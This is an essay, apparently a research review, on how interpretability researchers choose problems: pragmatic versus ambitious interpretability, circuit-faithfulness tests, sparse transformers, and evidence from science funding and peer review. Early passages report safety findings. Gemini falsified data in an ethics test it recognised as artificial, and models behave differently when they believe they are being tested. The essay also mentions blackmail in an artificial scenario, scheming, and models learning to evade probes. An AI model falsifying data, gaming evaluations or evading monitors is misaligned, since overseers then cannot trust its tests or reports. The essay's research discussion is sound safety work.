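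Google DeepMind has since found a proxy that works differently in another model. Suppressing test awareness made Claude Sonnet 4.5 behave worse, which suggested that awareness had been improving its behaviour. The team then studied Gemini on three sets of ethical tests. One set has 40 scenarios, such as a clinic that needs complete patient records for an audit but is missing some of the data. The team ran both versions of each scenario five times, for 400 runs in total. A language model then judged whether Gemini's reasoning treated the situation as artificial.

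Gemini misbehaved almost as often when it clearly thought a test wasn't real. It behaved better than usual if it suspected a trap or a safety test, but worse if it thought it was solving a puzzle or playing a role. In one run it recognised "a classic AI ethics test", then falsified the data anyway and praised "an incredibly clever puzzle". The team has no direct evidence that these beliefs caused the behaviour. But if researchers used steering to make Gemini take the tests as real, it might behave better, and Google DeepMind thinks this would be only weak evidence that the model was aligned. The same proxy task can therefore be much less informative about one model than about another.

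### Ideas that need more than two weeks

A two-week limit favours ideas that show promise quickly. Suppose 10% of ideas work, and half of those show promise within two weeks while the other half take eight. In 24 weeks, a researcher who stops each idea after two weeks can try 12 ideas and expect 0.6 quick successes. A researcher who gives each idea up to eight weeks can try only about three and expect about 0.3 successes, half of them slow. With these invented numbers, the second researcher does better only if a slow success is worth more than about three times as much as a quick one.

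The Google DeepMind team admits it may be giving up some breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of this work to do. The team thinks some researchers should follow their curiosity without these limits, but expects that too many already do because they enjoy it. It also points out that researchers can keep a hard problem and change their approach every two weeks. It would allow more time for work with slower feedback, such as designing a new kind of network.

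The team describes the limit more strictly in its instructions than in its reply to critics. Under the instructions, researchers extend once, then stop if they still have no proxy task. In the reply, the limit is a point at which they decide whether to continue, and new ideas or signs of progress are enough reason to do so. The difference matters for projects like Lu's. Two weeks plus one extension of the same length would have given her team four weeks, but it explored for a month or two before it had a clear result. Regular checks with an outsider would have kept the project from drifting without necessarily stopping it.

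### Can understanding survive the comparison?

Some critics worry that if researchers have to show results on a task, they will stop trying to understand models. Work on a model's internals is often slow and expensive, yet it is judged on the same measure as prompting and ordinary training. Only projects that improve results on that measure will continue, and a finding that explains a great deal without improving them may look like a failure. A project can also achieve neither aim, taking more time and money than a simple method while explaining less than basic research would.

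Google DeepMind replies that a proxy task can itself test understanding, such as finding a model's hidden goal or predicting exactly how a small change to a prompt will change the model's behaviour. The team's requirements also depend on what a project contributes. Someone who proposes a method has to compare it with baselines. Someone who explains a behaviour mainly has to make predictions that could turn out wrong, though the explanation must also matter for safety.

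This answers the worry in principle, but researchers can often predict behaviour without knowing anything about the mechanism. The researchers in the shutdown study did so and were happy to stop there. That was enough if they only wanted to decide whether Gemini was dangerous, but they would have needed to study the mechanism to learn how a large model weighs conflicting instructions.

### What the team did next

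The team's work in 2026 somewhat supports this worry. Its second update of the year, which team member Engels lists with the rest of the series, was about simple AI agents that look for differences in how two models behave. Shah and Farquhar say several other safety projects at Google DeepMind have already used this kind of agent.

The third update, Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, examines supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The team applied SFT to versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, then compared them with the finished models, which had also been through reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned versions and the finished models scored very similarly on tests of ethics, refusal, cheating and awareness of being tested. The team had not expected this, and now plans to intervene at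 the fine-tuning stage. It warns that the result may not hold for other models. One reader suggested that Google's reinforcement learning may simply do little for safety.

The obvious next step was to remove bad examples from the fine-tuning data. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that this often works surprisingly poorly and considers seven possible reasons. It looks at three traits that persisted in Gemini: negative emotion, confusion about dates, and blackmail in an artificial scenario. Google DeepMind then tried adding material instead, and *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes training Gemini 3 Flash on documents meant to give it particular values.

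Each of these projects addressed a problem that the previous one had exposed, and each was closely related to a decision that developers at Google could make. They are good choices by the test of relevance. But they are mostly about behaviour and training data, and hardly about what happens inside a model. The team had said in advance that it didn't mind whether people called its work mechanistic interpretability.

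Google DeepMind still studies model internals. Its *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) came out less than three weeks after the post on pragmatic interpretability. According to Shah and Farquhar, it gives outside researchers sparse autoencoders and related tools for the open Gemma 3 models. Nanda has worked on WorkspaceBench, a set of 3,356 questions that tests how well tools can translate a model's activations into text. This test is closer to what an auditor needs than reconstruction error is, though developers could still end up competing on the score.

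The team has also returned to a problem it had put off. In December 2025, it called detecting deception in models that reason in vectors (lists of numbers) instead of words extremely important, but too uncertain to study productively. Some months later, it had a model that posed a similar difficulty, DiffusionGemma, which goes through many steps before it produces its final text and passes vectors as well as words from one step to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines how far people can follow what such a model is doing. That question is broader than whether the model is deceiving them, but the example supports the team's advice that researchers should sometimes wait for a better proxy.

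### Who else has adopted the approach

Shah and Farquhar believe the change of strategy significantly influenced interpretability research outside Google DeepMind. Other researchers have noticed it. Barez and colleagues list pragmatic interpretability first among their six orientations, and Joshi and colleagues describe an "emerging shift" toward it. But nobody seems to have counted how many projects in 2026 began with a North Star or dropped a line of work after two weeks.

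Such a count would also have to distinguish researchers the post influenced from those who merely agree with it. Joshi and colleagues trace the idea of judging explanations by their use back to much older philosophy and to earlier work on explainable AI. Google DeepMind says its ideas aren't unique and names several people who argued for them first. Some researchers who now work this way would probably have done so without the post.

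The evidence that the procedure produces better problems comes mostly from the team that designed it. Google DeepMind calls its accounts of the fine-tuning and reasoning projects "stylised", meaning that it simplified their history. It says its confidence comes from many projects, but it hasn't published a list of those that followed the procedure and failed. AI models also changed while the team was changing its methods. By 2025 they were showing deception, test awareness and other behaviour that earlier models hadn't, so the team might have found more useful problems even with its old way of choosing them.

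Better evidence could come from the more than 70 pieces of outside work that Google DeepMind's wider safety team advised on in the two years to July 2026. For the interpretability projects among them, the supervisors could report which began with a proxy task, how long each spent on exploration, which ones they stopped and whether anyone used the results. They could also let some new projects run without a time limit and compare them with similar ones whose researchers had to check in after two weeks.

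## What is the case for seeking full understanding first?

Google DeepMind's team gave up on reverse-engineering whole networks when it turned to pragmatic interpretability. Within days, Leo Gao argued in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that other researchers should keep pursuing ambitious interpretability, which aims at full mechanistic understanding of neural networks. Gao studies interpretability at OpenAI and led its 2024 work on sparse autoencoders, but the post is a personal view. Gao admits that full understanding may be impossible but thinks the payoff would be large enough to justify the attempt.

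### What understanding would add

A model that behaves well in every test may have good values, or it may be scheming, which means hiding a bad goal until a better moment. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, so further behavioural tests may not distinguish them. Gao compares this problem to looking for a bug in a program. Programmers can print a few values and guess the rest, or use a debugger, which shows what the program is doing as it runs. With the debugger, they often discover wrong assumptions they didn't know they were making.

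This is a good argument for looking inside models, but pragmatic researchers do that too. It favours full understanding only where partial methods leave an important doubt. For example, when Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers couldn't rule out that their vector had removed some of the model's good behaviour along with its awareness of being tested. Knowing everything the vector changed could have settled the question.

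Gao also expects AGI to look very different from current models, and wants knowledge that will still apply to it. A developer who knows why a safety method works is more likely to see which changes would break it, while one who found the method by trial and error may learn this only when it fails.

A commenter on Gao's post thinks full understanding would also help with Nanda's worry that training a model against a tool may teach it to evade the tool. Developers could instead trace a fault to its cause and correct it there. The commenter thinks this might take ten years and a lot of help from AI.

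### How to test an explanation

Gao thinks researchers have good ways to tell whether they are getting closer to full understanding, and describes two kinds of test.

The first test measures feature quality. Researchers write an explanation of when a feature is active, such as "on words inside quotation marks", and use only that explanation to predict how active the feature will be on new text. They then replace the real values in the model with the predicted ones. If the model performs as well as before, the explanation has captured what matters about the feature.

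The second measures circuit faithfulness, or whether a circuit really does the work that researchers attribute to it. They usually test this by ablation, which means fixing a component at zero or at its average value so that it no longer responds to the input. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, use two measures:

faithfulness = *P*<sub>circuit</sub> / *P*<sub>full</sub>

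completeness = *P*<sub>ablated</sub> / *P*<sub>full</sub>

*P*<sub>full</sub> is the probability that the whole model gives to its answer. *P*<sub>circuit</sub> is the probability when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit, and *P*<sub>ablated</sub> is the probability when they ablate only the circuit. For a perfect circuit, *P*<sub>circuit</sub>/*P*<sub>full</sub> is 1 and *P*<sub>ablated</sub>/*P*<sub>full</sub> is 0. In one example, a small model reads "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" and gives "eat" a probability of 98%. A circuit of 11 neurons scores 0.95 and 0.2, so the model gives "eat" a probability of about 93% with the circuit alone and about 20% without it.

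A stricter test, causal scrubbing, swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that this should make no difference. Gao says that every existing method scores zero on the strongest tests anyone has devised, and sees this as plenty of room for progress. But a test that every method fails can't show which of two methods is better, so researchers have to use weaker tests. They also have little incentive to adopt a stricter test if it makes their results look no better than last year's. Gao proposes that the field give more credit for rigour.

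Google DeepMind would judge ambitious work by its results on practical tasks. The long effort to improve sparse autoencoders' reconstructions supports that view. Gao's tests are better than reconstruction error because they check claims about how a model works, but a circuit could pass them all and still be useless to an auditor.

### From 26 attention heads to a few neurons

The best-known circuit in a language model comes from GPT-2 Small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model does indirect object identification. For example, it has to finish a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. The next word should be "Mary", and on this task the model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The circuit consists of attention heads, components that move information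 from one word's position to another's. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice. Others use this to steer a third group away from "John", and that group copies "Mary" to the output.

The full circuit has 26 heads of seven kinds, and it failed the hardest of the team's own tests. Some of the heads make the circuit harder to explain. Backup heads start copying the name only when researchers ablate the heads that normally do it. Two other heads make the right answer less likely, perhaps to keep the model from being too confident. The explanation also leaves out the layers of neurons between the attention layers, although the model can't do the task if researchers ablate all of these neuron layers except the first.

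In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) made the problem easier by changing the model. They trained models on Python code and, at each step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace. For each of 20 simple tasks, the team then looked for the smallest set of parts that could perform it.

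One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. One neuron responds to any opening mark, and a second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model writes.

| | Indirect-object circuit | Quotation-mark circuit |
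|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 Small, trained in the ordinary way | Trained with nearly all weights at zero |
| Main parts | 26 attention heads with 64 channels each | Two neurons and two attention channels |
| What replaces the parts outside the circuit | Their average over similar sentences | Their average over all kinds of training text |

The newer test is stricter because an average over similar sentences still contains some information about the task, such as where the names go. Gao says the newer circuits explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

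But much of the improvement comes from the models, which the team trained to be interpretable. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari trained a one-layer model on a symbolic version of the indirect-object task, and the model needed only two attention heads to get every answer right. Circuit size therefore depends on the model as well as the researchers' methods. A fairer comparison is between sparse and ordinary models that predict text about equally well. When Gao and colleagues searched both for circuits in the same way, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller.

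In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls having to train special models a downside the team accepts in exchange for clean circuits. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and the team doubts they will ever match the most capable models. The team has also tried training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translator between their activations. The researchers changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened the text, then translated that change into the ordinary model's activations. This made the ordinary model much more likely to write the other mark. The same method had a weaker effect on a second task.

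The tasks are also very simple. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Gao's announcement of the paper, asked how the method would scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than a few neurons.

One of the circuits supports Gao's claim that understanding can give warning of a failure. It determines whether the model closes one bracket or two at the end of a list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. If the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, two brackets in 10 words or symbols give an average of 0.2, but two in 100 give only 0.02. The researchers therefore expected the model to make mistakes closing nested brackets in long lists, and it did, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Someone might have found this fault without the circuit by testing long lists, but the circuit gave the researchers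 a reason to test them.

### What later checks found

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on small models trained on simple stories. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits, as Gao's team had found. But the search could also produce a circuit for a task the model had never learned. Drori searched for a circuit that would write "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, and found one with about 30 parts that did so more than 95% of the time. The circuit for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she" had about 10 parts.

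Another test used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the pronoun refers to the first name. During the search, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by reversing the second's. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it can't simply have been reversing the second name's gender. Many of the searches nevertheless returned a circuit that worked that way.

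Drori set ablated parts to zero because this gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that setting them to their averages would have given more faithful ones. Gao's team used averages and checked some circuits by hand, and the team's prediction about long lists held for the full model, so its circuits may be sound. But Drori's results show that researchers can make circuits smaller and easier to read without making them more accurate. One commenter suggests letting an adversary choose which parts outside the circuit to ablate, so that a circuit can't pass because of a lucky combination.

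Methods for larger models can have a similar problem. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single set of activations. Anthropic has used a version that spans several layers to trace circuits in its production models. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, in a toy model whose workings were known, this kind of transcoder could match the model's behaviour while replacing a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts.

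Even in sparse models, most of the nonzero weights are hard to explain. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, had a language model write a short rule for when each sampled weight matters, then tested the rule on new text. In the sparse model from Gao's team, 15% of the nonzero weights had a reliable rule, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary model. Among the weights with the largest effects in sparse models, the share was roughly a quarter. That is a big improvement but far from full understanding, especially since the rules describe only when a weight matters and not what it does.

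Small interpretable models may be more useful for testing other tools. Korznikov and colleagues trained a model on children's stories in which only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer can be active at once. Because they knew what each neuron contributed, they could check whether other methods recovered it. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, a transcoder scored 0.71 and a sparse autoencoder 0.47. The team also found circuits for 15 other prompts, and 14 of these circuits needed 50 neurons or fewer to reproduce the model's prediction.

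Researchers may not always need special models to get simpler circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits built from the neurons of ordinary language models are as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoder features.

### Planning from impact

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected more broadly in the comments on Google DeepMind's post that reasoning about theories of impact, comparative advantage and payoffs within ten years steers people away from important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had developed the theories. If they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years, they might never have started that work.

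Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the vast majority of progress comes from what Ngo called "marginalist" approaches, which make things somewhat better without solving the whole problem. He concluded that people who think such approaches can substantially reduce the risk from AI should usually prefer them. For example, he thinks monitoring a model's written reasoning could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could be sure beforehand that it would.

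Ngo then clarified that the complaint was mainly about a shortage of work that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and whose success people could recognise in advance. Engineering might still reduce the risk, but Ngo thinks this would take luck and that engineering can also do harm. Shah agrees that any line of work might backfire but expects engineering to help substantially on average.

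Neither of them offers data. Newton and Darwin are famous because their curiosity led to discoveries, and the comparison leaves out people who spent decades on questions that went nowhere. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity also drove much of the AI progress that safety researchers now worry about. Ngo answered that the early researchers were trying to understand thinking, and that deep learning researchers set this aside for results that were easier to measure.

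Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind wants some undirected research, but thinks curiosity already drives too much of the field. This claim is hard to check without a survey of how researchers choose their problems. The team finds it hard to tell whether too many people are working on reverse engineering in particular.

### Training an AI to explain models

Jacob Steinhardt, who also worked on the indirect-object circuit, thinks both the pragmatic and the ambitious camps are missing something. In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025), he agrees with the pragmatic camp that researchers need measurable tasks, and with the ambitious camp that models build complicated computations out of simpler parts. He would train an AI assistant to work out how those parts fit together.

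Researchers first choose a task that should require knowledge of a model's internals, such as finding neurons that turn off a behaviour when ablated. They train the assistant on a very large number of examples, then find a way for people to learn what it has learned. Steinhardt's example is the Predictive Concept Decoder, in which one part of the assistant compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts. A second part receives only that list and has to predict the model's behaviour or answer a user's questions about it. A person can inspect what each answer was based on, because it has to come from the list.

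This approach can use more data and computing power, whereas Gao's team spent about a day of a researcher's time interpreting each of three simple circuits. But an assistant may learn to predict a model's behaviour through shortcuts that reveal little about its mechanism. Steinhardt presumes that a large enough assistant with enough data would come to understand the model completely, but even then people might not understand it. Steinhardt suggests rewarding assistants for making claims that people can test, or for helping people predict what the model will do.

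Researchers would also need tests that an assistant can't pass from memory. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the main groups of heads in the indirect-object circuit. GPT-5 credits the work to Anthropic, although Wang and most of the team were at Redwood Research. An assistant that seems to discover this circuit might only be repeating what it had read.

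### Does aimed research reach its aim?

Medicine has better data on whether researchers should start from a practical goal. In *The applied value of public investments in biomedical research*, Li, Azoulay and Sampat (2017) followed 365,380 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2007. They classed a grant as disease-oriented if its abstract matched a disease in a standard medical vocabulary, and about half of the grants qualified. They then checked whether private companies' patents cited the resulting papers.

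Patents cited work from 35% of the disease-oriented grants and 30% of the others. Grants that the NIH solicited for particular problems led to about as many patents as grants that scientists proposed themselves, and to slightly more links with approved drugs. Among grants that were not disease-oriented, research on simple organisms led to patents almost as often as research on animals closer to humans.

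The small advantage for disease-oriented grants doesn't show that they achieved their goals. Li and colleagues counted any patent in the life sciences, so a cancer grant would count as a success if it led to a treatment for AIDS. By a similar standard, interpretability research would get credit for discovering induction heads, which helped people build more capable models. The study also left out longer chains, in which a patent cites a paper that itself relied on NIH research, so it may understate the value of basic work.

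Citations don't show that a grant caused an invention either, because companies sometimes cite papers they didn't need. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015) tested for a causal effect using quirks in the NIH's rules for reviewing applications, which gave some research areas more money than others for reasons that should have had little to do with their promise. The additional money led companies to produce more patents. The comparison between 35% and 30% is still hard to interpret, because the kind of grant that patents cite most often may not be the kind that would lead to the most new patents if the NIH funded more of it.

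The main limit of the comparison with AI safety is time, because safety researchers may need results in less than ten years. Li and colleagues could follow the oldest grants for more than 25 years, and grants kept gaining links to patents as they aged. Research that wasn't disease-oriented seemed to take longer to contribute to approved drugs. Patient-oriented research stopped gaining links to drugs sooner than other research did. If Li and colleagues had stopped counting after ten years, basic research would probably have looked worse.

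### What the choice depends on

The better choice depends on how much time is available. Suppose, for illustration, that an aimed project has a 20% chance of producing a useful tool within three years, a basic project has a 40% chance but needs ten, and the tools would be equally valuable. If three years are certain to be available, the basic project is better only if the chance of having all ten is above 50%. Google DeepMind wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and especially values results within two to five. AI systems that do much of the research could shorten the basic project, which would strengthen Gao's case even if powerful AI arrives soon.

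The choice also depends on how similar future models will be to present ones. Google DeepMind expects the first truly dangerous systems to be fairly similar to today's language models, in which case practical tests on current models should remain informative. If they are very different, those tests will be less informative, but so may circuits found in small models. Google DeepMind says much of what mechanistic researchers do doesn't transfer well even now. The fault with long lists carried over from sparse models to ordinary ones, but the two were similar in design and ability. Superposition may be a better subject for someone who expects a big change, since it has stayed relevant across several designs.

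People also disagree about whether partial understanding is enough. Google DeepMind thinks networks have some clear structure that drives their most important behaviour, along with many messy rules that matter less, and is willing to leave many of those rules unexplained. Partial understanding was enough to show that Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect test score was less reliable than it looked, but it couldn't show that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, because the mechanism could be in the unexplained part.

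One of Gao's critics thinks no person could ever have a complete answer, because that would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere in the model. The critic also asks why the work should still be called ambitious if its goal is only a more reliable answer. Gao's approach could still be worth pursuing if it gave auditors more reliable answers than probes and steering do. Researchers could test this by planting a hidden goal in a sparse model and checking whether auditors learn anything from its circuits that they would miss with the simpler methods.

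## Who sets the agenda, and can they tell what will matter?

Newcomers to interpretability probably find problems through a list, a mentor's project, a grant or a job, and seldom choose in the abstract between full understanding and practical tests. Other people have already decided what those lists, projects, grants and jobs cover. How well the field serves safety therefore depends partly on those people, and on whether anyone can tell in advance which problems will matter.

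### Lists and mentors

In late December 2022, Neel Nanda began posting *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. It graded problems by difficulty and came with a spreadsheet where people could list what they were working on. Whole chapters covered toy language models and small networks trained on algorithmic tasks, which a beginner with little computing power could start on immediately. Three years later, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind was advising against work on such models, so anyone still working through those chapters was following advice Nanda had largely abandoned.

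The 2025 list by Sharkey and colleagues has 29 authors, and Apollo Research compiled it on behalf of the funder Schmidt Sciences. It gives about 17 pages to problems with interpretability's methods and foundations and about nine to applications such as monitoring and prediction. The authors argue that the methods have to improve before many of the benefits can follow. They know the obstacles well because they work on them, but specialists in taking networks apart will also tend to list problems from their own specialty. Counting which problems researchers took up from either list, and tracking what came of them, would help show whether such lists influence what researchers work on or mostly record what they already want to do.

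Mentors have more direct influence. According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, the programme places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. The fellows amount to a fifth of the roughly 600 people who worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025. What the fellows study depends largely on which mentors MATS accepts, and MATS used that influence in early 2025 to cut the share of interpretability projects.

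MATS also tries to find applicants with good judgement. For its summer 2026 cohort, about 394 of some 600 applicants at one stage took a test in which they assessed a hypothetical research direction. The analysis measures whether their scores predict how mentors rank them. Even if they do, high scores and high rankings could both go to people whose projects turn out not to matter.

### Access, grants and customers

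AI companies decide who can study their strongest models from the inside. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) describes work done through Anthropic's fellowship programme. In one experiment, an AI agent improved an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. An outsider with the same idea could not have tested it on that version.

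Funders influence topics by announcing what they will pay for. In 2025, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for better ways to evaluate what AI models can do, with typical grants of $0.2 million to $5 million over six months to two years. That call was not about interpretability. But in the same year, Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas, several of which involved studying models' internals. (It has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving.)

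Companies that sell interpretability have a different reason to choose a problem, since they need customers. Goodfire, one such company, raised $50 million in 2025 and another $150 million in February 2026. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes its main plan for shaping AI systems, which is to use interpretability during training. Suppose a developer trains a model on maths solutions written in a pirate's voice. The model gets better at maths but also starts talking like a pirate. Goodfire wants to let the developer see both changes as they happen and keep only the maths. It has found that simply removing the direction for pirate speech from the training signal fails, because the model learns to talk like a pirate in another way.

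Goodfire argues that the field has lacked a measure of progress tied to a result people want, and that this goal provides one. Researchers can check whether their tools made training produce the intended behaviour, which is a much better test than reconstruction error. But this test rewards control over behaviour that someone can already specify, and a customer is more likely to ask for fewer false statements than for a search for goals that nobody suspects the model has.

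This plan also conflicts with auditing, because a tool that helped train a model may no longer be an independent check on it. Goodfire suggests training with one set of techniques and testing with another. It also reports that a probe can keep detecting false statements after billions of words' worth of training against it, if the probe reads a frozen copy of the model. If that holds more widely, it weakens Nanda's old worry that training would teach models to evade the tool, but the evidence so far comes from Goodfire, which stands to benefit.

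### Reviewers with too much to read

Most academics also have to satisfy conference reviewers. ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 meeting and collected 76,139 reviews, nearly four per paper. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models mathematically how authors and reviewers adapt to each other under that kind of load.

In the model, a share *x* of authors write whatever is most likely to be accepted, while the rest explore. A share *y* of reviews rely on superficial signs of quality, while the rest check the claims. The extra reward for writing to be accepted is

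*D*<sub>author</sub> = *α* + *βy*

and the extra reward for superficial reviewing is

*D*<sub>reviewer</sub> = *γ* + *κx*

When *β* and *κ* are positive, each group's shortcut makes the other's more attractive. Suppose, using invented values, that *α* and *γ* are both −1 and *β* and *κ* are both 2. Each reward then changes sign at a share of one half. If 40% of authors and 40% of reviews take the shortcut, exploring and careful checking bring higher rewards, and both shortcuts fade away. If 60% of each do, both shortcuts spread under the same rules.

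A temporary push, such as a few years of rewarding checking well, could therefore have a permanent effect if it moved a conference across the boundary. Liu and colleagues present this as a possible mechanism and don't estimate where any real conference lies relative to the boundary. In interpretability, a conference on the dangerous side would be full of polished new methods that nobody had tested on an auditor's problem. The large share of papers that already offer new methods is consistent with this outcome, but it has other explanations too.

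### Paying for people and paying for topics

The best evidence that institutions can change what scientists do comes from biomedical funding. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) chooses people instead of projects. It funds them for five years at a time, is lenient at their first review, and lets them change direction. A standard NIH grant pays for a specific project, usually for three to five years, and renewal depends heavily on results.

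The study followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, and compared them with 393 who had won prestigious early-career awards and mostly relied on NIH money. HHMI's support was associated with 39% more publications and 96% more in the top 1% by citations. The HHMI scientists also published 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than the worst-cited paper they had written before their appointment. They more often moved into topics that were new to them. The increase in both highly cited papers and flops is what one would expect if they were taking more risks.

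However, HHMI looks for scientists who are about to do something important, and it may have seen promise that their publication records don't show. Azoulay and colleagues reweighted the comparison group to match the HHMI scientists' earlier careers, but this corrects only for differences they could measure. HHMI also gave its scientists prestige and generous budgets as well as time. The study is good evidence that the whole package is associated with bolder research, but weaker evidence about which part matters. A safety funder would also choose among people with much shorter records.

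In *The Elasticity of Science*, Kyle Myers (2020) found that it takes a substantial amount of money to get scientists to change topics even slightly. Myers studied who applied to NIH calls for research on particular subjects. Scientists were less likely to apply when a call was further from their earlier work, and more likely to apply when it offered more money. Comparing the two effects shows how much extra money would offset a change of topic. To take invented numbers, if a change lowered the chance of applying by two percentage points, and an extra $500,000 raised it by one, the change would cost $1 million.

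Targeted grants may still be worth it, because they tended to attract more productive scientists. Myers estimates that this could more than make up for the extra cost. Funders should be more careful about assuming that a grant changed what someone works on, since applicants can describe existing plans in the language of a new call. A young safety researcher with no other offer might change topics for much less money than an NIH scientist, who can usually apply for an ordinary grant instead.

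Even where money does encourage risk, it may not do so for everyone. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (Ke, Pan and Mao, 2025) summarises a study of the European Research Council, which funds individual scientists. Early-career winners were more likely to take up risky research than rejected applicants, but the study found no such effect for established scientists. The council had also been less likely to fund people with a record of risky work.

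### How well reviewers predict success

All of these institutions have to judge research before anyone has done it. Fischer (2026), in *Scientific Promise*, quotes the philosopher Paul Feyerabend's complaint that no one can guarantee an idea is worth researching without first doing the research. Fischer thinks scientists don't have to rely on hope alone, because a project can have visible signs of promise, such as an experiment likely to give a clear signal. Fischer also separates a project's value for knowledge from its value for other ends, such as better health. Safety is one of those other ends, so a panel that is excellent at recognizing good science could still be poor at predicting what an auditor will need.

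The largest test of grant reviewers' foresight is *Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015), which examined more than 130,000 NIH project grants funded between 1980 and 2008. Among these, a score about ten percentile points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer later patents. This remained true after Li and Agha accounted for the applicant's earlier publications, grants and institution, so reviewers seemed to see something in the proposals that the applicants' records didn't show.

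Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) replied in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. They reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20%, because reviewers now have to choose mostly among applications of that quality. Within that group, the scores were poor at separating productive grants from unproductive ones.

Both papers can be right. A 15% difference is easy to detect in a very large sample but can still be of little use for choosing between two proposals. Suppose about two-thirds of grants fall within a factor of 3.3 of the typical number of citations. If a score one standard deviation better raises citations by 15%, the better-scored of two random grants will get more citations only about 54% of the time. A panel that used such scores to fund thousands of grants would gain something overall, but a funder choosing three interpretability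 projects from ten would learn little from them.

Neither analysis could follow the proposals that the NIH rejected. A study of funded grants will underrate reviewers if they are mainly good at removing hopeless applications, and overrate them if they also reject the best unusual ideas.

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) describes a test for that second problem. The researchers ran a real grant competition at a leading medical school and randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 evaluators, for 2,130 evaluations, so that evaluators couldn't pick the proposals they already liked. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals, meaning those that combined medical subjects earlier papers had not combined, and to proposals close to their own expertise.

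That shows a consistent preference, though possibly a reasonable one. Very novel proposals may fail more often, and the experiment measured scores but didn't follow what the projects achieved. The harsher marks for familiar subjects are harder to explain as favouritism. Experts may notice more faults in work they know well, so an interpretability specialist could judge a circuits proposal more harshly than an equally weak one about training data.

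Other evidence is mixed. Ke and colleagues cite a Swiss programme in which scientists who did novel work got lower ratings and fewer awards. But Liu and colleagues describe a study of 139 Austrian proposals in which human reviewers were more likely to choose the ones they considered novel. When GPT-4o was given the same proposals, it was no more likely to choose novel ones.

AI reviewing has improved a great deal since GPT-4o. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, report that AI reviews of finished articles now beat those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. But an article already contains its results, and checking whether the conclusions follow from them is easier than guessing which of two untried projects will be worth doing.

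### Judging safety proposals

Anthropic has a test of that harder skill for AI safety. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write research proposals and asked experienced safety researchers to score each from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each set independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. A model taking the test has to identify which of two proposals the researchers preferred.

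The researchers' disagreement with one another may be the most important result. Before discussion, their estimated rate of agreement was 53%, barely above chance. Sometimes one of them had misread a proposal, but they also disagreed about whether particular techniques would work. Estimated agreement rose to 68% for strongly held judgements made after discussion. It was 77% for the 92 pairs in the final test, which included only strong judgements in which the scores differed by at least two points.

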